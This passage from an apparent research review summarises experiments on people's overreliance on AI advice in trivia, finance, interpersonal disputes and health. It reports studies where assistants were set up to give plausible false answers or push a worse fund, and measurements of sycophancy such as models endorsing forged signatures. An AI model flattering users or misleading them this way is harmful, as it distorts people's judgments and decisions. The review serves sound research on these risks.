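Jones and colleagues told their participants not to look anything up, but Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, let theirs check the evidence. They gave 917 people three rounds of questions about news and history, each with short videos that contained the answers. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For part of this second group, the assistant answered normally for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third.

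In the third round, people who had watched the relevant part of the video were only 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than people without AI. Among those who had not watched it, accuracy fell to about 20%, roughly 30 points below people without AI who hadn't watched it either. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

Participants chose whether to watch the video, so those who skipped it may have been less careful to begin with. But access to the assistant also led more people to skip it. Without AI, people watched the relevant segment before answering 75% of the questions. With AI, they gave 42% of their answers after asking the assistant and without watching any video, and this share grew from the first round to the third. Skipping the video made sense while the assistant gave honest answers, since it saved time and raised accuracy.

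Participants checked answers against the video more often when the assistant was deceptive. For short videos, they asked the assistant and then watched the relevant segment for 7.9% of answers with the honest assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. An implausible answer can evidently prompt a check, but most of the false answers were plausible. Møller and colleagues stress that their result concerns trust built by earlier good answers, so it does not show how people would treat an assistant that lied from the start.

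### Preferring human advice but following AI

Many people say they distrust AI, but that may not protect them from its errors. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, tested whether disliking AI reduces its influence in an experiment with more than 1,250 people. The study was published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* and reported by the Ukrainian news site Ракурс in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*. Most participants first said they would rather have advice from a person than from AI. They then made investment decisions with real money at stake, received recommendations from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their choices. They moved as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's.

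The researchers compare this to learning styles. Someone may prefer watching a video but learn more from a text, and similarly, they argue, people's reasons for liking an adviser differ from their reasons for using its advice. Earlier work at the university suggested the same. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice*, ran a similar investment game with 138 people and then with 578, and Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reported that people used AI and human advice to a similar degree.

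Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found an even wider split in three paid experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, yet most picked the professional when they could choose. Dislike of chatbots may therefore keep people from opening one but do little to stop them from following its advice once they see it. If so, that dislike protects people less as search engines and office software show AI answers that users didn't ask for.

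Most investment choices have no answer that an experimenter can mark as wrong, so Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two imaginary index funds, one worse than the other in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points. One that promoted the worse fund lowered the share choosing the better fund by almost 30 points, even though comparing the two funds would have shown that the advice was bad. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also influenced people's choices, but less.

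### How far the rates apply outside the laboratory

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots cause harm. The experimenters arranged for the AI to be wrong, which makes overreliance look far more common than it is. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, for example, about 90% of the answers people gave with access to Step 3.5 Flash were wrong when no money was at stake. In the team's own checks, stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on one of the six film questions but often got the others right. If a chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions and users accept 80% of its wrong answers, they will accept an error on only 4 questions in 100, and many of those errors will be harmless.

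Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they were instead measuring blind deference. When a chatbot is usually right, following it is sensible, so an experimenter cannot tell whether people who follow it are deferring blindly. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong so that nobody could describe the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

The reply is only partly convincing. Participants didn't know that the questions were chosen to defeat the model, and many had probably used chatbots that were right much more often than wrong, so relying on the AI may have been reasonable. The experiment does show that being wrong did little to stop an answer from being accepted, which we need to know to estimate the harm from the errors chatbots still make. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much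 if the AI were usually right. Reliance is harder to excuse in the feedback groups in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because those participants had watched the assistant fail four times.

The experiments also had lower stakes than many real decisions. A wrong answer about a film or a billiard ball hurts nobody, and Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy. Small payments made people somewhat more careful in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, so the risk of poisoning a child would presumably make them more careful still, though no one has shown by how much. People at home can also look things up or ask a friend, but the video study suggests that many won't when the chatbot has been right so far. Participants had little reason to be suspicious, apart from a line in Jones and colleagues' instructions. That probably makes the experiments more realistic, since ordinary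 users seldom expect a popular product to mislead them.

### When people stop following

Feedback had the clearest effect. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, a record of failure reduced persuasion only when participants learned the correct answers. Persuasion fell to a level indistinguishable from chance only when people had both this feedback and a firm answer of their own. Seeing the evidence first-hand also helped considerably, and having money at stake helped slightly.

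Participants' trust fell much less when they noticed an error without outside confirmation. In the experiments without feedback, participants often rejected false claims in the early conversations, when they felt sure of their own answers. On the last question, they still trusted the assistant as much as other participants trusted one that had always been right. Those in Experiment 2 rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, but still followed it. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

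Feedback is rarely this quick and clear outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, that the results of financial or dietary advice can take a long time to appear, and that a failed job application has many possible causes. Someone who asks for advice about a dispute with a relative may never learn whether the advice was good. The nurse who looks up a dose learns within two minutes whether the chatbot was right, but someone who moves their savings on its advice may wait ten years and then attribute a poor result to the market.

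## Laboratory tests of human-like manner, flattery and explanations

People who never find out whether an answer was right have to judge it by how it looks and sounds. Researchers test the effect of presentation by keeping a chatbot's answers fixed and changing how it delivers them. For example, a chatbot can give a nurse the same wrong dose in one bare line or with reasons, links, a friendly greeting and praise for the question. If more nurses follow one version than the other, the presentation must have made the difference.

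### Reasons, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. They looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that the chatbot was unreliable. The team then ran an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight two-option questions, with one reply from an invented chatbot called Theta to help with each. Each reply was right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of reasons, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants gave Theta's answer as their own.

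| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare answer** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **With reasons** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **With links** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **With reasons and links** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with a bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The wrong answer was often what participants would have guessed anyway. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing Theta's, so the figures don't distinguish people it misled from people who were already mistaken. The differences between the rows are more informative.

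Giving reasons raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by almost 5. Participants given reasons also felt more confident and wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points but lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

Participants clicked on a link only 22 to 28% of the time when links were available. If the people who clicked account for the whole 10-point drop, more than a third of them must have changed their answer because of what they read. That is plausible, since 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the links contradicted it. But links also raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong, and some participants said that an answer with links seemed more credible. Kim and colleagues took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them real, relevant and mostly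 accurate. A chatbot that cites pages that don't exist or don't support its claims could make readers more confident without helping them notice its errors.

The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right and how much harm its errors do. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and people treat its replies as they treated Theta's. Adding reasons to replies that already have links would lead users to accept about 62 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. That would be worthwhile for trivia questions but perhaps not for questions about drug doses.

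Reasons can also expose an error. Three of the twelve paragraphs defending a wrong answer accidentally contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent reasons or no reasons. The result comes from only three questions, which may have been easier anyway. Users also get little protection from such contradictions when a model's wrong answers come with consistent reasons.

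### Agreement with the user

When a user asks about a quarrel, a chatbot has no page to link to, and it can please the user by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote, for example by telling someone who confesses to doing something wrong that they did what was right for them.

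Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When prompts described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

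Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit is a poor standard because its users tend to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues say their result holds when they use paid online workers' judgments instead. Maier and colleagues' own experiment also supports that result. In live chats, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the other person was doing, compared with 47% of human advisers.

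Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged their side to be wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm users about as often as leading commercial models do and another to avoid affirming them. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows the effect of the flattering version relative to the other.

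| | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined dispute, tone also varied** | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| **Imagined dispute, supposed author also varied** | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| **Real dispute, live chat** | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the real disputes, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Among those who had received the disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering advice. The letters are closer to behaviour than ratings of intentions are, though apologising in a letter written for a researcher is easier than apologising in person.

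Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and rated the flattering chatbot higher for ability and integrity. They were also 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. If they do return, flattery increases both the number of answers they receive and the chance that they act on one. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. In the second experiment, its influence was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective, so a user may mistake agreement for an independent opinion.

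These experiments changed the advice itself as well as its manner. One group was told they were right and the other that they were wrong. There was no neutral group because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. In the imagined disputes, the flattering reply was also wrong by the crowd's standard, so accepting it resembles overreliance, but nobody knows who was at fault in the real disputes.

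Maier and colleagues tested whether a flattering adviser changes how much people pledge to charity. They recruited 600 people and excluded 28. About a quarter of the remaining 572 served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one and more inclined to agree with them. They pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of several pounds.

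The advice itself may explain the null result. The amounts the AI suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model outside a conversation how it would divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, so it evidently adapted to the user in conversation. Participants' final pledges also stayed close to the preferences they had stated beforehand, so there was little disagreement in which their greater trust in the AI could have swayed them.

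This fits with Cheng and colleagues' results better than it first appears, because they compared approval with disapproval, whereas Maier and colleagues' AI advisers never openly challenged anyone and the human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations. A flattering chatbot may do most of its harm by confirming a bad decision that a franker adviser would have questioned. An experiment that measures only changes of mind would not detect that harm.

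### Why a human-like chatbot might earn more trust

Flattery and reasons would affect readers even if they came from an obvious machine. Separately, people may believe a chatbot more because it seems like a person. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar trace this anthropomorphic trust to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Someone who applies this rule has a reason to doubt a chatbot's advice about a sick relative, but a conversational reply makes the rule seem not to apply. Sundar adds that such replies feel tailored to users because they address their exact questions.

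People may also believe that machines are more objective and accurate than humans, and a friendly tone needn't weaken that belief. If so, users credit a chatty chatbot with both a person's understanding and a machine's precision.

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked in a questionnaire. Some of these cues, such as understanding the question, also make a chatbot more useful, so it is hard for designers to make it less human-like without making it less useful.

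### Conversation, warmth and checking

Liao and Sundar tested their account on 477 people, who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the falsehoods was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. When the assistant was more conversational, people found the false information more credible and applied the negative machine heuristic less.

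The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. One group couldn't, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had to click a verification button before going on, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon did little, and trust fell only among people who used a button. This makes sense, because a general warning applies to every answer, whereas the check showed whether this one had evidence behind it. Nearly half of the people with a choice clicked. They were probably more doubtful to begin with, so the button might reduce trust less among those who didn't click.

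Participants rated how credible the answer was but made no decisions about cancer treatment. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have lowered people's trust in true answers.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. Half of the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the rest saw one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

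People were more likely to agree with wrong answers from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. The estimated odds were roughly double, so a person with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. But the data fit anything from a negligible effect to nearly four times the odds. There is also little evidence that warmth increases agreement more for wrong answers than for right ones. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the threshold.

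Warmth did not detectably reduce accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Warmth also did not change how often people checked. Yazan and colleagues therefore describe its influence as indirect, in that a friendly tone may have made people slightly more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflicted. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they decided whom to believe, and four of them disliked it.

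Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. People who trusted chatbots less opened more pages, but the researchers measured trust after the task, when some participants had already noticed the chatbot making errors. Most people therefore didn't reserve their checks for the answers most likely to be wrong.

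Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict higher accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. For example, French Guiana has more forest per person than any country but isn't a country. Search would probably help more with questions about standard drug doses. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. People who seek a second AI opinion may therefore be more accurate anyway.

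### Whether human-likeness changes what people do

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the largest direct test, with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and chatted with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth and interest in the user. The least human-like had a robot emoji and stuck to the facts. Afterwards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards.

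Across the six countries, people found the first version more human-like and sent it more messages, but entrusted it with about as many points as the second. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. People also rated the two versions equally competent and intelligent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that seeming human raises trust only when a chatbot also seems able to help and to share the user's goals.

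The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one that looked and wrote like a person but wasn't especially sociable. These results are tentative because six outcomes, three human-like designs and six countries make 108 comparisons, and about five would pass the usual significance test by chance. Participants in Egypt, India and Japan didn't reliably see the most human-like version as more human than the least human-like one, so the results there are a weaker test of the effects of human-likeness.

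Entrusting points to a chatbot after a chat about food is also different from taking its medical advice. Two other experiments were closer to advice-taking, and they found no effect of a human-like manner on people's decisions or judgments. *More Isn't Always Better* compared groups of AI advisers with and without a human-like presentation. The presentation did not change how much people relied on the advice or how accurate they were, although participants found the human-like advisers more useful in a task about dating. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm, informal tone had no detectable effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

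In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the AI's reply, which is a stronger human cue than a friendly tone. Those participants trusted the reply more and were more willing to return to its author. But the reply's effect on their judgment depended on what it said about their conduct, and was no greater than when the same text was labelled as AI.

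Experiments show that a human-like manner can change how people rate a chatbot and how much they talk to it, but the evidence that it changes whether they act on its answers is weak. The best support is Yazan and colleagues' result for wrong answers, which is a single, imprecise estimate. The null results are stronger evidence because they come from larger samples and several kinds of task. However, they all come from brief encounters, and people may need longer to become attached.

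In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and acted like a friend. Participants at first rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder about ending the conversations. They rated the friendlier versions no more helpful than the colder ones.

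Participants also reported how much they relied on the chatbot, including whether they acted on its advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. The friendlier versions raised this score by 2.7 points out of 100. Talking about emotional and personal matters instead of government policy raised it about three times as much, by 8.6 points, and that gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The scores are self-reported, and four weeks of short sessions are much less than the months of attachment described in some lawsuits against chatbot companies.

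## Trials of health and personal advice

Researchers have run trials on problems that people bring to chatbots, such as a sudden headache, a stalled career or trouble with a partner. Participants discussed their own lives in some trials and played patients invented by doctors in others. In most laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants answer questions they had no reason of their own to ask.

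### Following advice on one's own problems

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults in July 2025 who broadly matched the UK population. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups, all of which talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had been told to treat its advice with caution. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

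Participants in eight of the nine groups discussed a problem of their own. Each of these groups had a different version of the model's instructions, covering every combination of three choices: whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether they included personal details such as the participant's age, questionnaire scores and problem. The control group talked about a hobby or interest.

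Across the eight groups, 75.6% of participants reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and neither of the other instructions made a detectable difference. The four-point increase is small, but GPT-4o had little information about participants beyond a questionnaire. A commercial chatbot may remember months of conversations, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personalisation could have a larger effect there.

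The control group's figure is a reason to read the 75.6% with care. Three in five people in that group said they had taken the chatbot's advice about a hobby, though few people urgently need such advice. Some had probably planned to do what it advised anyway, and so must some of the people who reported taking advice about exercise or a job application.

The worst errors would do less harm if people were more careful when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether they were by having a model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each person's main piece of advice was. They did not detect that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose, and people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Very few conversations produced advice in the highest-stakes category,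 which covers decisions such as divorce, so the result applies mainly to smaller steps.

The researchers take this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the risk. That may be true, but nearly all the advice was sound, and following sound advice on a serious matter is appropriate reliance. A stricter test would measure whether people also follow bad advice when the stakes are high, but researchers couldn't ethically give participants bad advice about their real marriages.

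The trial found little gain in well-being to weigh against any harm from the advice, though it didn't measure every benefit, such as a better job. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on matters such as mood, anxiety and sleep into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened markedly in about 6 to 8% of participants. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Motivated people may simply be more likely both to act and to feel better.

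### How often harmful advice would have reached someone

To protect participants, the researchers trained a smaller model to spot harmful advice, using about 6,300 examples that doctors, counsellors and careers coaches had rated. Whenever the smaller model flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote a new one before the participant saw anything. The team later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or 0.96%, would have seen at least one such reply. Instructions that stressed safety didn't detectably lower the rate.

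Multiplying this share by the rate of following gives a rough estimate of how many people would have acted on harmful advice:

0.0096 × 0.756 ≈ 0.007, or about 7 people in 1,000

The estimate assumes that people would follow a harmful suggestion as often as they reported following the advice in general. That rate is probably too high, because a 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who acted on any one of them could truthfully report following the advice. Suppose a chatbot makes ten suggestions and the user has a 13% chance of acting on each. The chance of acting on at least one is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%, close to the figure in the trial. But the chance of acting on one particular harmful suggestion is 13%, which would lower the estimate to about 1 person in 1,000.

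The estimate could also be too low, because the team reviewed only the replies that the filter had flagged, so the 22 leave out anyone who received harmful advice that it missed. The professionals also often disagreed about what counted as harmful. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across the subjects. The trial can therefore show only roughly how many people received harmful advice, somewhere between one and several per 1,000 conversations, and not all of them would have come to harm.

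### How right answers get lost

The main evidence on underreliance comes from a trial of medical self-assessment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

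The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 (Meta's open model), Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full case directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate somewhat under half. The groups did not detectably differ in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of all answers to that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

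Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the right answers disappeared.

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model given the full case** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Model in conversation with a user** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **User's final answer** | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

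**Incomplete information from the user** explains part of the drop between the first two rows. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. One user with gallstones, for example, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors routinely ask for such details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

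**Poor answers from the model** explain the rest of that drop. Some models focused on an unimportant phrase in the user's message, and one gave someone in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the most alarming example, which involved a bleed around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. That was an important clue, but GPT-4o could have asked the first user about it, and the other symptoms were already worrying.

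The largest loss came from **good answers that users didn't take up**. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but users named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. So in at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user didn't name one.

People may have underrelied on the chatbot without distrusting it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users ended up listing, 39% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. Someone who picks a wrong suggestion over a right one relies too much on one part of the reply and too little on another. More trust wouldn't have helped that person much, but a reply that clearly identified the most likely or most dangerous condition might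 have.

Going to the right place for care usually matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition, but the models were worse at recommending where to go. Even when given the full case, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Users who copied those answers exactly would have outscored the actual participants by about 13 percentage points, but would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

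Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on individual cases did not predict those of real people, and neither did scores on medical exam questions. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only in these ways could therefore miss most of the losses in the table.

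### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and tested three models that are now well out of date. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. Two studies from 2026 address different parts of that question.

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) examined in *CARE-BENCH* whether newer models ask for the details that patients leave out. They turned 500 medical consultations and questions into messages that reveal a patient's symptoms in stages, then tested 11 models on a sample of them, without human users. When the patient hadn't yet said enough for anyone to recommend a level of care, the right response was to ask for more. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models did this only 33.5% of the time, and often recommended care straight away instead.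 A reply could also fail by burying its questions under other advice. For example, ChatGPT answered "I feel dizzy" with tips on sitting down, a long list of emergency signs and only then some questions. Information would probably still get lost between human users and these models, though perhaps less than in 2024.

The other study, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) by Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, looked at whether people follow advice from o3, a later OpenAI model. The 385 UK participants read an invented case and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They then read o3's advice and chose again. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, those who trusted it more were more likely to switch to it, but the correlation was 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation.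 A general inclination to trust technology had almost no correlation with switching (0.07).

Kopka and colleagues asked about trust after the second choice, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. The real link between trust and following advice could therefore be even weaker. The experiment also had a narrower purpose than Bean and colleagues' trial. It was meant to validate a questionnaire, not to find out whether a newer chatbot leads people to better decisions than a search engine does.

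### How people rate medical answers

Other researchers have asked people to judge medical advice without acting on it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, where doctors reply. GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, also answered the questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into more and less accurate ones. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople imagined that they were the patient and rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

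| | Rated as valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Inclination to follow (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors' answers** | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| **More accurate GPT-3 answers** | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| **Less accurate GPT-3 answers** | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the less accurate answers at least as highly as the doctors' and not far below the more accurate ones. The differences in how inclined they were to follow the advice could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

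The title's claim that people "over trust" such answers depends on how bad the less accurate ones were, which is uncertain. An answer could be placed in that group because most of the physicians marked it "maybe" accurate, even if none called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated GPT-3's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the supposedly poor answers may therefore have been as good as what a patient would have received on the site. Many of the doctors' replies were also terse and full of typing errors, which made them easy to beat on presentation. The experiment does show that laypeople distinguished only weakly between better and worse GPT-3 answers, as people did between right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

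People may instead judge an answer by who gives it and whether it fits what they already believe. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared these influences in an experiment with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. All the advice was meant to be accurate, but only some of it matched common expectations. For a patient with chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care. The counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

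On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. Describing an AI as a medical specialist therefore did not make its advice more credible to them. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources. Participants also rated whether the patient should take the advice, on a four-point scale. Those ratings differed by 0.28 points between intuitive and counterintuitive advice, about twice the difference between the human nurse and the AI sources.

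If people act on such judgments, they will be more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answer that matches common sense than a correct one that contradicts it. The penalty for counterintuitive advice was more than twice as large for chest pain (0.48 points) as for a question about diet and cholesterol (0.20). Doubting surprising advice to stay at home with chest pain does fairly little harm, since someone who is wrong to doubt it spends an unnecessary evening in a hospital waiting room. The same doubt would be dangerous if the surprising advice were to go to hospital with symptoms that seemed trivial.

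Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence, but advice can surprise people without contradicting their beliefs. A suggestion to ask a former colleague about vacancies, for example, may surprise someone only because they hadn't thought of it. Participants also rated their own surprise, so the result doesn't show that surprise caused them to follow the advice.

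Not everyone preferred the human nurse. People who were more sceptical of doctors and more confident in managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and didn't appear for ChatGPT. These people may also be the least likely to check an AI's advice with a clinician. The general preference for the human nurse is weak evidence that people would resist a chatbot's advice in practice, since participants in Merkle's financial experiments chose the human professional but followed ChatGPT's advice more often.

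### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged the urgency of a patient's condition (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and made 16 variants of each, changing the patient's race or sex, adding a friend's opinion, or mentioning an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

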